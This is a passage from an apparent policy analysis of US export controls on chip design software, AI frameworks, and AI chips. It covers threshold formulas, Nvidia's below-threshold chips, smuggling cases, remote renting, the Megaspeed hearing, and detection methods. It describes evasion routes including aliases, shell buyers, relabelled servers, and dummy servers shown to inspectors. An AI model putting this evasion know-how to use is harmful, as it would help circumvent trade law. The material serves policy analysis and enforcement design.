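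Huawei provides a longer test. The United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019, so it has had no legal access to new versions of American design software for over seven years. In March 2023 it announced that it and several domestic firms had developed tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above. Five months later it was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor. The announced tools do not account for that chip, so Huawei was probably using foreign software installed before the ban, unlicensed copies, or domestic tools it had not disclosed. In each case, the software ban did not stop a well-funded company from designing advanced chips. It may have slowed the design work, but nobody outside Huawei has measured by how much.

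### Aliases and foreign offices

The best-documented evasion of a software control led to Cadence's guilty plea. The United States listed the National University of Defense Technology in February 2015 because of its supercomputers for military and nuclear simulations, but Cadence kept selling to it under the name Central South CAD Center. The Department of Justice found that Cadence's database gave the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, while the university's campus was at 54 Deya Road. BIS counted 56 violations over five years, involving about $45 million. Some of the goods went on to Phytium, a Chinese chip company linked to the university, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

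Cadence had reason to know who the customer was, so better screening would have caught this sale. BIS did not formally warn Cadence about the alias until November 2021, more than six years after the listing. Nobody can see a downloaded program from outside, whereas a satellite photograph or factory inspection can reveal a shipped machine.

Companies can legally avoid some controls by using a foreign office. The May 2025 letters applied to parties located in China, so under their wording a Chinese chip designer's subsidiary in Singapore could have obtained the software and used it there, unless it was a military user. The designer's engineers in Shanghai might then have logged in remotely. BIS's long-standing position on software that users can run but not download suggests this would often have been lawful, although Thompson Hine thinks the 2024 rule on keys may cover some online services.

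Unlisted affiliates are another way around the controls, as they were for equipment. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. It then suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, again as part of a trade truce (Jones Day, 2025). A drafter can close both gaps by applying a software control to any company with a Chinese parent, as BIS has done for AI chips since 2023. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips uses the same test, but none of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists restricts sales of design software.

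### Chinese design software

Chinese vendors already sell tools for most individual steps, but they have struggled to supply a complete set. Empyrean, the largest, estimates in its half-year report that it is in the second tier of vendors, behind Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens (证券时报's *华大九天上半年营收同比增长12.95% 市场份额居本土EDA企业首位*). Its 2025 revenue was 1.325 billion yuan, or about $185 million, according to *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网. That is roughly 5 percent of Caixin's figure for the Chinese market in 2024. The 中财网 article also cites a broker's view that Empyrean's tools cover 80 percent of the steps in designing digital chips.

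Verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation are important steps in chip design, and Empyrean has been buying companies to fill its gaps in them (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). One purchase was a controlling stake in Easy-Logic, a specialist in simplifying a circuit's logic, for about $33 million (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*).

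Huawei has worked on connecting chip design programs from different vendors. On 24 November 2026 it presented a chain of Chinese design tools that it had tested on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The chain includes software from Phlexing, a Hangzhou company, for calculating the resistance and capacitance of wires and for checking power delivery. Phlexing's chairman called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain. If so, China had no such chain during the 2025 ban. Huawei has not said which manufacturing process the chip was designed for, or how its speed and area compare with those of the same design made with foreign tools.

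Most Chinese designers still seem to prefer the foreign programs. Empyrean's revenue grew by 13 percent in the first half of 2026, a year after the ban, while the broker had predicted growth above 40 percent a year from 2026. The company lost 45 million yuan and spent 73 percent of its revenue on research. Customers may have signed long contracts with foreign vendors as soon as the ban ended, which would delay any switch. Still, if they were rushing to replace American software, Empyrean would probably have grown faster from such a small base.

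In May 2026 Huawei announced a plan to fold flat circuits into layers, which would shorten the distance signals travel and raise density without better lithography machines. Cao (2026) reports in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* that Empyrean and researchers at Peking University have since released tools for such designs, though analysts told her that Chinese vendors still face great difficulty. If the plan works, Chinese companies will be using design software to compensate for the EUV ban. Withholding tools for stacked designs would then strengthen the lithography control, but Chinese tools are arriving while the method is still new.

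### PyTorch, CUDA and CANN

Developers need other software to train models on a finished chip. They write a model in a framework, usually PyTorch, as a series of operations on large blocks of numbers. PyTorch records the operations, works out how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, and passes the arithmetic to libraries written for that chip.

On Nvidia chips, those libraries belong to CUDA. They include fast routines for multiplying matrices and exchanging data between thousands of processors. Developers can write custom routines in CUDA's programming language for operations the libraries lack. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. Huawei also supplies an adapter that connects CANN to PyTorch.

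| Layer | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips | What a government could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with Huawei's adapter, or Huawei's own MindSpore | Nothing, since the code is public |
| Libraries for arithmetic and communication | CUDA, partly closed | CANN | Nvidia's closed libraries |
| Drivers and firmware | Nvidia, partly closed | Huawei | Nvidia's new versions |

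### Why published code lies outside export law

The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting source code on a public website is enough to qualify for this exemption, with a few exceptions for encryption. The exemption also covers published model weights. It does not depend on who downloads the code, so a company on the Entity List may lawfully use PyTorch. Meta, which created PyTorch, handed it to a non-profit foundation in 2022, and Huawei joined that foundation as a leading member the following year.

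BIS could try to narrow the exemption, but the government has tried to restrict publicly available software before. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Strong encryption then counted as a munition, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Export law did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

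Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because it required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption method and its code. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court decided. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the constitution's protection of free speech covers source code. A licence requirement for publishing PyTorch code would meet the same free-speech objection.

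The encryption controls had some effect while they lasted. American companies sold weakened versions of their web browsers abroad, and most foreign users kept the encryption that came with them. But a French researcher broke one of the weakened keys in eight days in 1995, and foreign firms offered stronger products. The controls delayed stronger encryption for ordinary users, who had the least interest in evading them, and hardly affected anyone with the skill to find a better program.

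Restricting training frameworks now would be even less effective. Chinese companies already have complete copies of PyTorch, a licence to modify it, and engineers who help develop it. Baidu and Huawei also have their own frameworks. To stop publishing new versions would deny updates to China, but also to every university and company that relies on them.

### Withholding CUDA

Nvidia lets anyone download CUDA, but it keeps the source code of important libraries private and restricts redistribution. Software distributed on those terms probably does not count as published code, so the government could require a licence for it. The November 2026 rule on remote access is already a small step in this direction because, according to Morrison Foerster, it covers software associated with advanced chips as well as the chips themselves.

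A wider ban on CUDA would affect Nvidia chips that a chip control has failed to stop, including smuggled ones. However, CUDA normally has no expiring license key, so one employee in a third country could download each new version and send it on. Nvidia could make future versions check in with a server before they run, which would give it control over users like that of design software vendors. The check would also lock out legitimate users with no internet connection and give customers everywhere a reason to worry about depending on Nvidia. Versions already installed would keep working on the chips they were made for.

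A ban on CUDA could also help Huawei. Chinese developers have been slow to write for Huawei's Ascend chips partly because they can get Nvidia chips and know CUDA well. If they could no longer rely on CUDA, they would have to put more work into CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend, and Huawei would gain the users it needs to find and fix CANN's faults. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code, which should make it easier for outsiders to contribute.

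### What moving a model to Ascend costs

A model written entirely in standard PyTorch operations can run on an Ascend chip after fairly small changes. Each custom routine adds work, because engineers have to rewrite it for a processor whose memory and arithmetic units are laid out differently. They must then divide the model differently among the chips and check that the results match, since small differences in rounding can spoil a long training run. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because the chips exchange less data and a crash loses less work.

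The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, so it trained on Nvidia chips and used Ascend chips to run the model. The newspaper attributed the failure to unstable performance, slower links between chips and inferior software. Better software would have solved only part of the problem.

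Poor software reduces a country's computing power more as the country relies more on its own chips. Under a chip ban alone, the hypothetical country described earlier has 140,000 H100-equivalents in year 1 and 210,000 in year 5. Domestic chips make up about 10,000 of these in year 1 and 116,000 in year 5. If poor software keeps domestic chips below their rated performance while foreign chips reach theirs, the shortfall affects about 7% of the country's rated capacity in year 1 and 55% in year 5.

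| Useful compute, in thousands of H100-equivalents | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips reach 100 percent of their rating | 140 | 161 | 210 |
| Domestic chips reach 80 percent | 138 | 150 | 187 |
| Domestic chips reach 60 percent | 136 | 140 | 164 |

At 60 percent the country loses 46,000 in year 5, almost as much as the 52,000 that the equipment control removed. This loss follows from denying the country Nvidia chips, so no government has to impose it separately. It lasts only until Huawei and its customers improve the software, which they are probably doing all the time.

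### When AI rewrites the software

AI agents are reducing the work needed to rebuild a program without its source code. In October 2026, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the code of commercial games, work that had taken volunteer teams years. Mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had also appeared. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can check the rebuilt game against the original.

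An agent moving a model from CUDA to CANN can check every operation against the Nvidia version, so it can rewrite a routine, compare the results and try again without a person checking each attempt. Making the new version fast is harder, because the agent has to run it on real Ascend chips and may need thousands of them to test how they exchange data. I expect AI to reduce the engineering work of porting sooner than it closes the performance gap.

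Chip design software is harder for AI agents to rebuild than a game. Agents with access to an installed copy could compare its output with that of a Chinese replacement on as many designs as they liked, so every copy in China, legitimate or stolen, could be used to develop the replacement. But the programs that approve a layout for manufacturing must also match what the fab produces. A Chinese vendor needs SMIC's measurements for that, so it can improve these programs only as fast as SMIC makes test chips. None of the rebuilt programs reported in 2026 was a chip design tool.

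AI is speeding up design work in both China and the United States. Empyrean says its agents cut one design task from four weeks to one (PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026)). On 30 September Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys, a model specialised in chip design. If American designers get much better AI tools than Chinese designers do, a ban on design software could become more valuable for a time, even as older programs become easier to copy.

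Synopsys does not want to lose the Chinese market to Empyrean. Its chief product officer said in October that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to build similar tools for customers there, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which relays Nikkei Asia. A laboratory that helped build such a tool would probably learn much about how Synopsys's software works, and would keep that knowledge after any later ban. A government that wants to keep control of design software should therefore review these partnerships before they begin, and examine the training data and technical help Synopsys would provide as closely as the finished program.

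## Restricting AI chips and checking where they go

AI chips are physical objects that have to be shipped, so a government can test them, count them and, in principle, find them again. To restrict them, it must first define which chips are covered, and manufacturers will then design chips that fall just below the threshold. It must also find out whether chips it allowed into one country have been moved to another, or are being used remotely by customers in a third.

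### How a chip threshold is written

Control list entry 3A090 defines a restricted AI chip by two numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formulas:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

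MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so an official can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rule doesn't count the doubled speed that makers also advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips the zeros.

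Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, which is equivalent to 989.5 trillion without it. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is 19.4.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second, 16-bit | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
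| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 |

The entry has two tiers for processors:

- 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

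The H100, H200 and B200 are well within the first tier. The H20 is outside both tiers, by 32 points of TPP and 0.3 of density.

### How Nvidia designed chips to fall below the line

The October 2022 rule covered chips that reached a processing score of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processing speed of its A100 and H100, slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS replaced that test with the present one, which does not include link speed.

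The performance density limit is meant to stop companies from selling many small chips, each under the TPP limit, for customers to join together. To stay under the density limit, a chipmaker must use more silicon per unit of performance, which costs money. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs a die larger than 750 square millimetres to escape 3A090.b. The H20 meets this condition because it has the H100's full-size die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres, or four of the largest dies that a scanner can print in one exposure. Adding cheap, older silicon to the package does not help, because only dies with fin or gate-all-around transistors count towards the area.

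The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia used this exemption too, making the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower version of its best gaming card, for China.

A second set of thresholds applies to the factories. TSMC could not tell that the design firms ordering certain dies were acting for Huawei, so since January 2025 a chipmaker has had to presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from a designer that the US government has approved or authorised, or by certifying that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and was packaged outside China. The factory estimates the transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of its process by the area of the die, so it does not have to rely on the customer's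 count. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS narrowed the ways a designer without approval can overcome the presumption in November 2026.

### Why memory speed matters as well

The H20 does 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic but reads its memory faster, which makes it better at one important task, generating text for a single user. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read all of the language model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, an H100 at peak speed needs about 21 milliseconds to read all 70 gigabytes, and an H20 needs 17.5. The arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, takes the H20 only 1 millisecond. Memory speed is therefore the limit, and the H20 produces about 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100.

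The H20 loses its advantage in a busy data centre, where a server reads the weights once for many users but does more arithmetic for each additional one. By the same rough calculation, which leaves out the memory each conversation takes up, the H20 falls behind once it serves more than 22 users at once. With 64 users it needs about 61 milliseconds per step, while the H100 still needs 21. Training is also mostly limited by arithmetic and by the links between chips. A threshold based only on TPP will therefore miss chips that are good at running models, and one based only on memory will miss chips that are good at training them.

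In April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to export the H20 and any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. A separate entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own and sets the limit at 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres, nearly four times the limit.

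### What Washington permits

The April 2025 letter stopped H20 sales and cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August President Trump agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the much faster H200 and MI325X for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra.

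BIS wrote this into its regulations on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, so BIS drew the line about 1 percent above a product it had already decided to allow. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

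- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. This rules out a new chip designed to sit just below the line, as the H20 was.
- Shipments of it to China stay at or below half of shipments to American customers, and do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of each batch.
- The buyer screens its own remote customers, and the exporter lists any who are in China, Russia or five other named countries, or in Macau, or who have a parent company there.

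Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. By May the government had approved 272,000 chips, some for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms that help the Chinese military, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

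| Chip | American position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H20 | Needs a licence under the April 2025 letter |
| H200, MI325X and slower chips already on the American market | Case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau |
| Blackwell and newer generations | Presumption of denial |
| Any restricted chip, for a Chinese-owned company outside China | Presumption of denial |

Oddly, because of the rule in the last row, a licence application to send an H200 to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, while an application to send the same chip to the same company's data centre in Malaysia is presumed to be refused.

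### What Beijing permits

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. American approval of the H200 made little difference in the first half of 2026. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

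Beijing relaxed its position that month. Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply to buy H200s if they specified how many they wanted and why, and The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) puts the possible total at under 200,000. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, attributes the change to a shortage of training chips, which Beijing wanted to ease temporarily while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong would be the easiest place to put them because American law treats it as part of China.

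Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, the quarter's sales equal roughly 70,000 to 95,000 H200s, or the same number of H100-equivalents, since the two chips have the same rated arithmetic performance. Technopolis News reports that Beijing had been refusing most deliveries before Nvidia stopped. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told it that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. The two governments' permissions therefore need to be tracked separately. The American licensing policy is still in force, so sales could resume without a new rule.

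### Shell buyers and resale through third countries

Nvidia sells some chips directly and many through server builders, such as Super Micro and Dell, and through a few large distributors, which sell to a great many resellers. Under American law, neither Nvidia nor the server builder is responsible for what a reseller does later, unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that a seller must ask questions when something looks wrong, and may not avoid knowledge by telling its staff not to ask. The reseller is also liable wherever it is, but American officials need a foreign government's help to inspect the books of a reseller abroad.

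A buyer can exploit this arrangement by setting up a company with no visible link to China, ordering servers for a plausible use in Malaysia or Singapore, and then shipping them to China.

| Case | How the chips moved | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and TSMC, until 2024 | Other design firms ordered the dies | More than 2 million Ascend dies, by CSIS's estimate |
| Texas, October 2024 to May 2025 | Straw buyers; workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s |
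| Florida, 2024 and 2025 | A sham property company, then Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s exported; agents stopped 50 H200s and ten computers with H100s |
| Singapore, 2024 | False statements about the end user; servers went to Malaysia | About $390 million of servers |
| Super Micro staff, 2024 and 2025 | A Southeast Asian buyer had the servers repacked for China | $2.5 billion sold to the buyer; at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks of spring 2025 |

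The Texas company pleaded guilty. The Florida, Singapore and Super Micro rows list allegations from the authorities' charges, and Super Micro, the company, was not a defendant. At around $30,000 a chip, the Texas case involved about 5,000 chips. The Super Micro case is several times larger than the other American prosecutions combined. Its main defendants were insiders at a manufacturer, and a check on customers would not have caught them.

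### How many smuggled chips reach China

CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because customs services don't count chips shipped under a false description, so the evidence came largely from press reports and dealers' claims.

The Financial Times used a different method a month later, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. It concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 letter. Dealers were offering a rack of eight B200s for about $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would have bought about 16,000 B200s, or 37,000 H100-equivalents by TPP. A full year at that rate would bring in about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

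These two figures are close, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both depend on deals that journalists happened to see. The $510 million in the Super Micro indictment covers a single buyer over a few weeks of the same spring, so the total may be higher than the Financial Times's "at least" figure. A range of 100,000 to 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents a year seems reasonable for planning. In the autumn of 2026, legal H200 imports probably exceeded smuggling for at least one quarter.

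### Renting chips in foreign data centres

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them, and until November 2026 this was usually legal. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal described one arrangement in which an Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks of Blackwell servers, containing about 2,300 chips, for around $100 million, and a Shanghai AI company, INF Tech, was to use them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips. An export lawyer it interviewed thinks this training may have happened in data centres outside China.

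Renting now appears to be a larger channel than smuggling, judging by the money involved. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rule on remote access to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, whereas smuggling at the Financial Times's rate is about $4 billion. Part of the forecast loss must be sales to other customers in Southeast Asia who will wait longer for licences, so the gap is smaller than it looks, though still large.

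Under the rule of 19 November 2026, the licence requirement for chips going to such data centres starts when Chinese-owned customers get more than 12,000,000 of total TPP. That is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The Indonesian arrangement would be about seven times over. Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the limit harder to avoid:

- Sites that share work over a network as one system count as a single data centre.
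- The rule applies to chips already installed if their owner later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if the owner took no part in the original export.
- Putting an American chip inside a foreign-made server does not take it out of the rule.
- Operators who were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

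In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told bona fide data-centre operators in guidance that they did not need to stop what they were doing. The November deadline therefore reversed the government's position within six months. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting.

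The limit still leaves room for useful work. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that auditors would use to measure a customer's consumption:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A tenant with 758 H100s, at an assumed 40 percent utilisation over 90 days, can do about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about 2.3 percent of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. It is too little to train a frontier model, but enough for substantial research or for serving many customers. A tenant could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators without any one of them noticing.

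### Megaspeed

The most prominent test of these controls is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators want to know whether some of that hardware ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's account comes mainly from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said he learned of the US investigation in 2024, and that Megaspeed later seemed not to want Nvidia to look at some of the chips at its data centres (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). The chips usually arrived inside computers that stayed in boxes for weeks or months before being installed. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation.

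For years Nvidia had said it had no evidence that its advanced chips were reaching China illegally. At the hearing, Huang said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside. But he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible and was still investigating it and its affiliates. He blamed the length of the supply chain and attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). American law does not hold Nvidia responsible for diversion that far down the supply chain unless it knew.

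Senators of both parties doubted that Huang had known so little. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said he had lied to the public and to investors when he denied that chips had been diverted. Huang replied that he had believed what he said. Warren also challenged Nvidia's statement to licensing officials that the Chinese military was unlikely to rely on American chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, ordered Nvidia to preserve its records. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott treats remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as part of the same problem as smuggling.

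The senators also questioned Huang about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He said he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy, but admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board about the relationship. The relationship matters for export controls because a supplier is supposed to judge its customers at arm's length. The Justice Department is investigating.

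Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent Megaspeed's computers in Southeast Asia lawfully, but shipping the computers to China would have been illegal. Public evidence does not yet establish how many, if any, were shipped there.

### Which check catches which route

| Check | Shell company at the time of sale | Computers diverted before installation | Chips moved after installation | Chinese tenant renting remotely |
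|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | No | Only if silence triggers an inquiry | Yes | No |
| Inspection | No | Yes, if inspectors open the boxes | Yes | No |
| Short-notice return of chips | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer checks by the seller | Often | No | No | Sometimes |
| Audits of cloud providers | No | No | No | Yes |

BIS cannot do all of this itself. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect it to remain short of resources even if Congress approves the request. They recommend giving much of the work to exporters and to independent auditors whom BIS would accredit.

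**Signal delay.** A server at a known place, the landmark, sends a chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that is unique to that chip and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 100 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there cannot respond in under 26 milliseconds. An accomplice in Singapore cannot respond for the chip without its key. Delaying the response makes a chip look farther away, which can hide its location but cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore.

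Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, so a practical time limit has to be longer than a signal would need over a straight fibre. A smuggler with a fast private line could therefore pass the check from farther away than intended. Placing landmarks close to the data centres that need watching allows a tighter limit. Someone who takes over a landmark server, or extracts a chip's key, can defeat the check completely.

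Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated a simple version on H100s, and Nvidia has since released its own, Fleet Intelligence. Its use is optional, which is a serious limitation because smugglers will not use it. The method also does not work on a chip that has no power and no network connection. Megaspeed's boxes sat in that condition for weeks or months.

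**Inspections.** Inspectors compare serial numbers in a data centre with export records. According to the Super Micro indictment, the conspirators set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers while the real machines were already in China, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors therefore need to verify people's identities and switch on the equipment, because a powered-up chip can prove its identity with its secret key and a copied label cannot. Live video costs less than a visit, but the auditor has to give unpredictable instructions because software can now fake video in real time.

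**Return requests.** BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A modest number of requests is enough to reveal large-scale diversion. If a share *f* of a buyer's chips has gone missing, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 95 percent chance requires 29 requests if 10 percent of the chips are missing and about 60 if 5 percent are. The burden on owners would be small. One American supercomputing centre already replaces about nine in every 2,000 of its chips each year because of faults alone. Nobody has yet used this method to enforce an export control.

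**Customer checks.** Before a sale, the exporter collects the buyer's ownership records, directors, intended use and addresses, and screens them against the government's lists. Automated services can trace shareholdings through several layers of companies, but only as well as their data allow. A patient smuggler can get around these checks by buying an established business whose need for chips looks genuine. Cloud firms can run the same checks on tenants, and the November rule requires them to know who ultimately owns each large tenant. They would also need to share information with each other, as banks do about fraud, to notice a tenant splitting its work among several firms.

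Return requests and signal checks both need a registry of which chip should be where. BIS's licensing files record what exporters shipped, not what a data centre holds today, and ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventories. A small group of approved foreign data centres already has to keep an inventory and report twice a year, and BIS could extend that duty to other large buyers. A registry would expose two owners who claim the same serial number, or a reseller whose purchases exceed its sales. It would miss chips that change hands in third countries whose governments do not cooperate, and it would contain false entries wherever owners lied and nobody checked. Some proposals for an international AI treaty rely on the same kind of registry.

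### What the pending bills would require

The *Chip Security Act* would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips, using whatever techniques are feasible when it becomes law. Nvidia's optional tool, or something like it, would become a condition of export. As introduced, the bill would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has moved or that someone has tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

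The *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS explicit power over chip renting, which the November rule can reach only through the export of the chip. That power would matter most for completed data centres, because an operator that already has all the hardware it needs can ignore a threat to its future supplies. The *AI Overwatch Act* would let congressional committees review and block licences for advanced chips going to China, much as they review arms sales. The chip legislation that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the annual defence bill includes a ban on Blackwell sales to China.

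None of this alone would detect a computer that leaves a warehouse before anyone plugs it in. A drafter could close that gap by adding a deadline to the location requirement. Every exported chip would have to respond to a landmark server within, for example, 60 days of delivery, and the buyer could receive no more chips until that chip had responded or an inspector had opened the box.

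## Restricting model weights and access to models

An inspector can find a smuggled chip because it is in only one place at a time, whereas a trained model is a file that can be copied with no loss in performance. Most customers never receive the file and pay only to use the model remotely. A rule about models can therefore restrict sending weights to a particular recipient, using a model remotely, or publishing weights for anyone to download.

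### How a file differs from a service

When a customer uses a model remotely, chips in the developer's data centre run the weights on the customer's prompt and send back only the answer. The developer can cut off one account, or every account, within minutes by changing a setting, but it cannot retrieve answers it has already sent.

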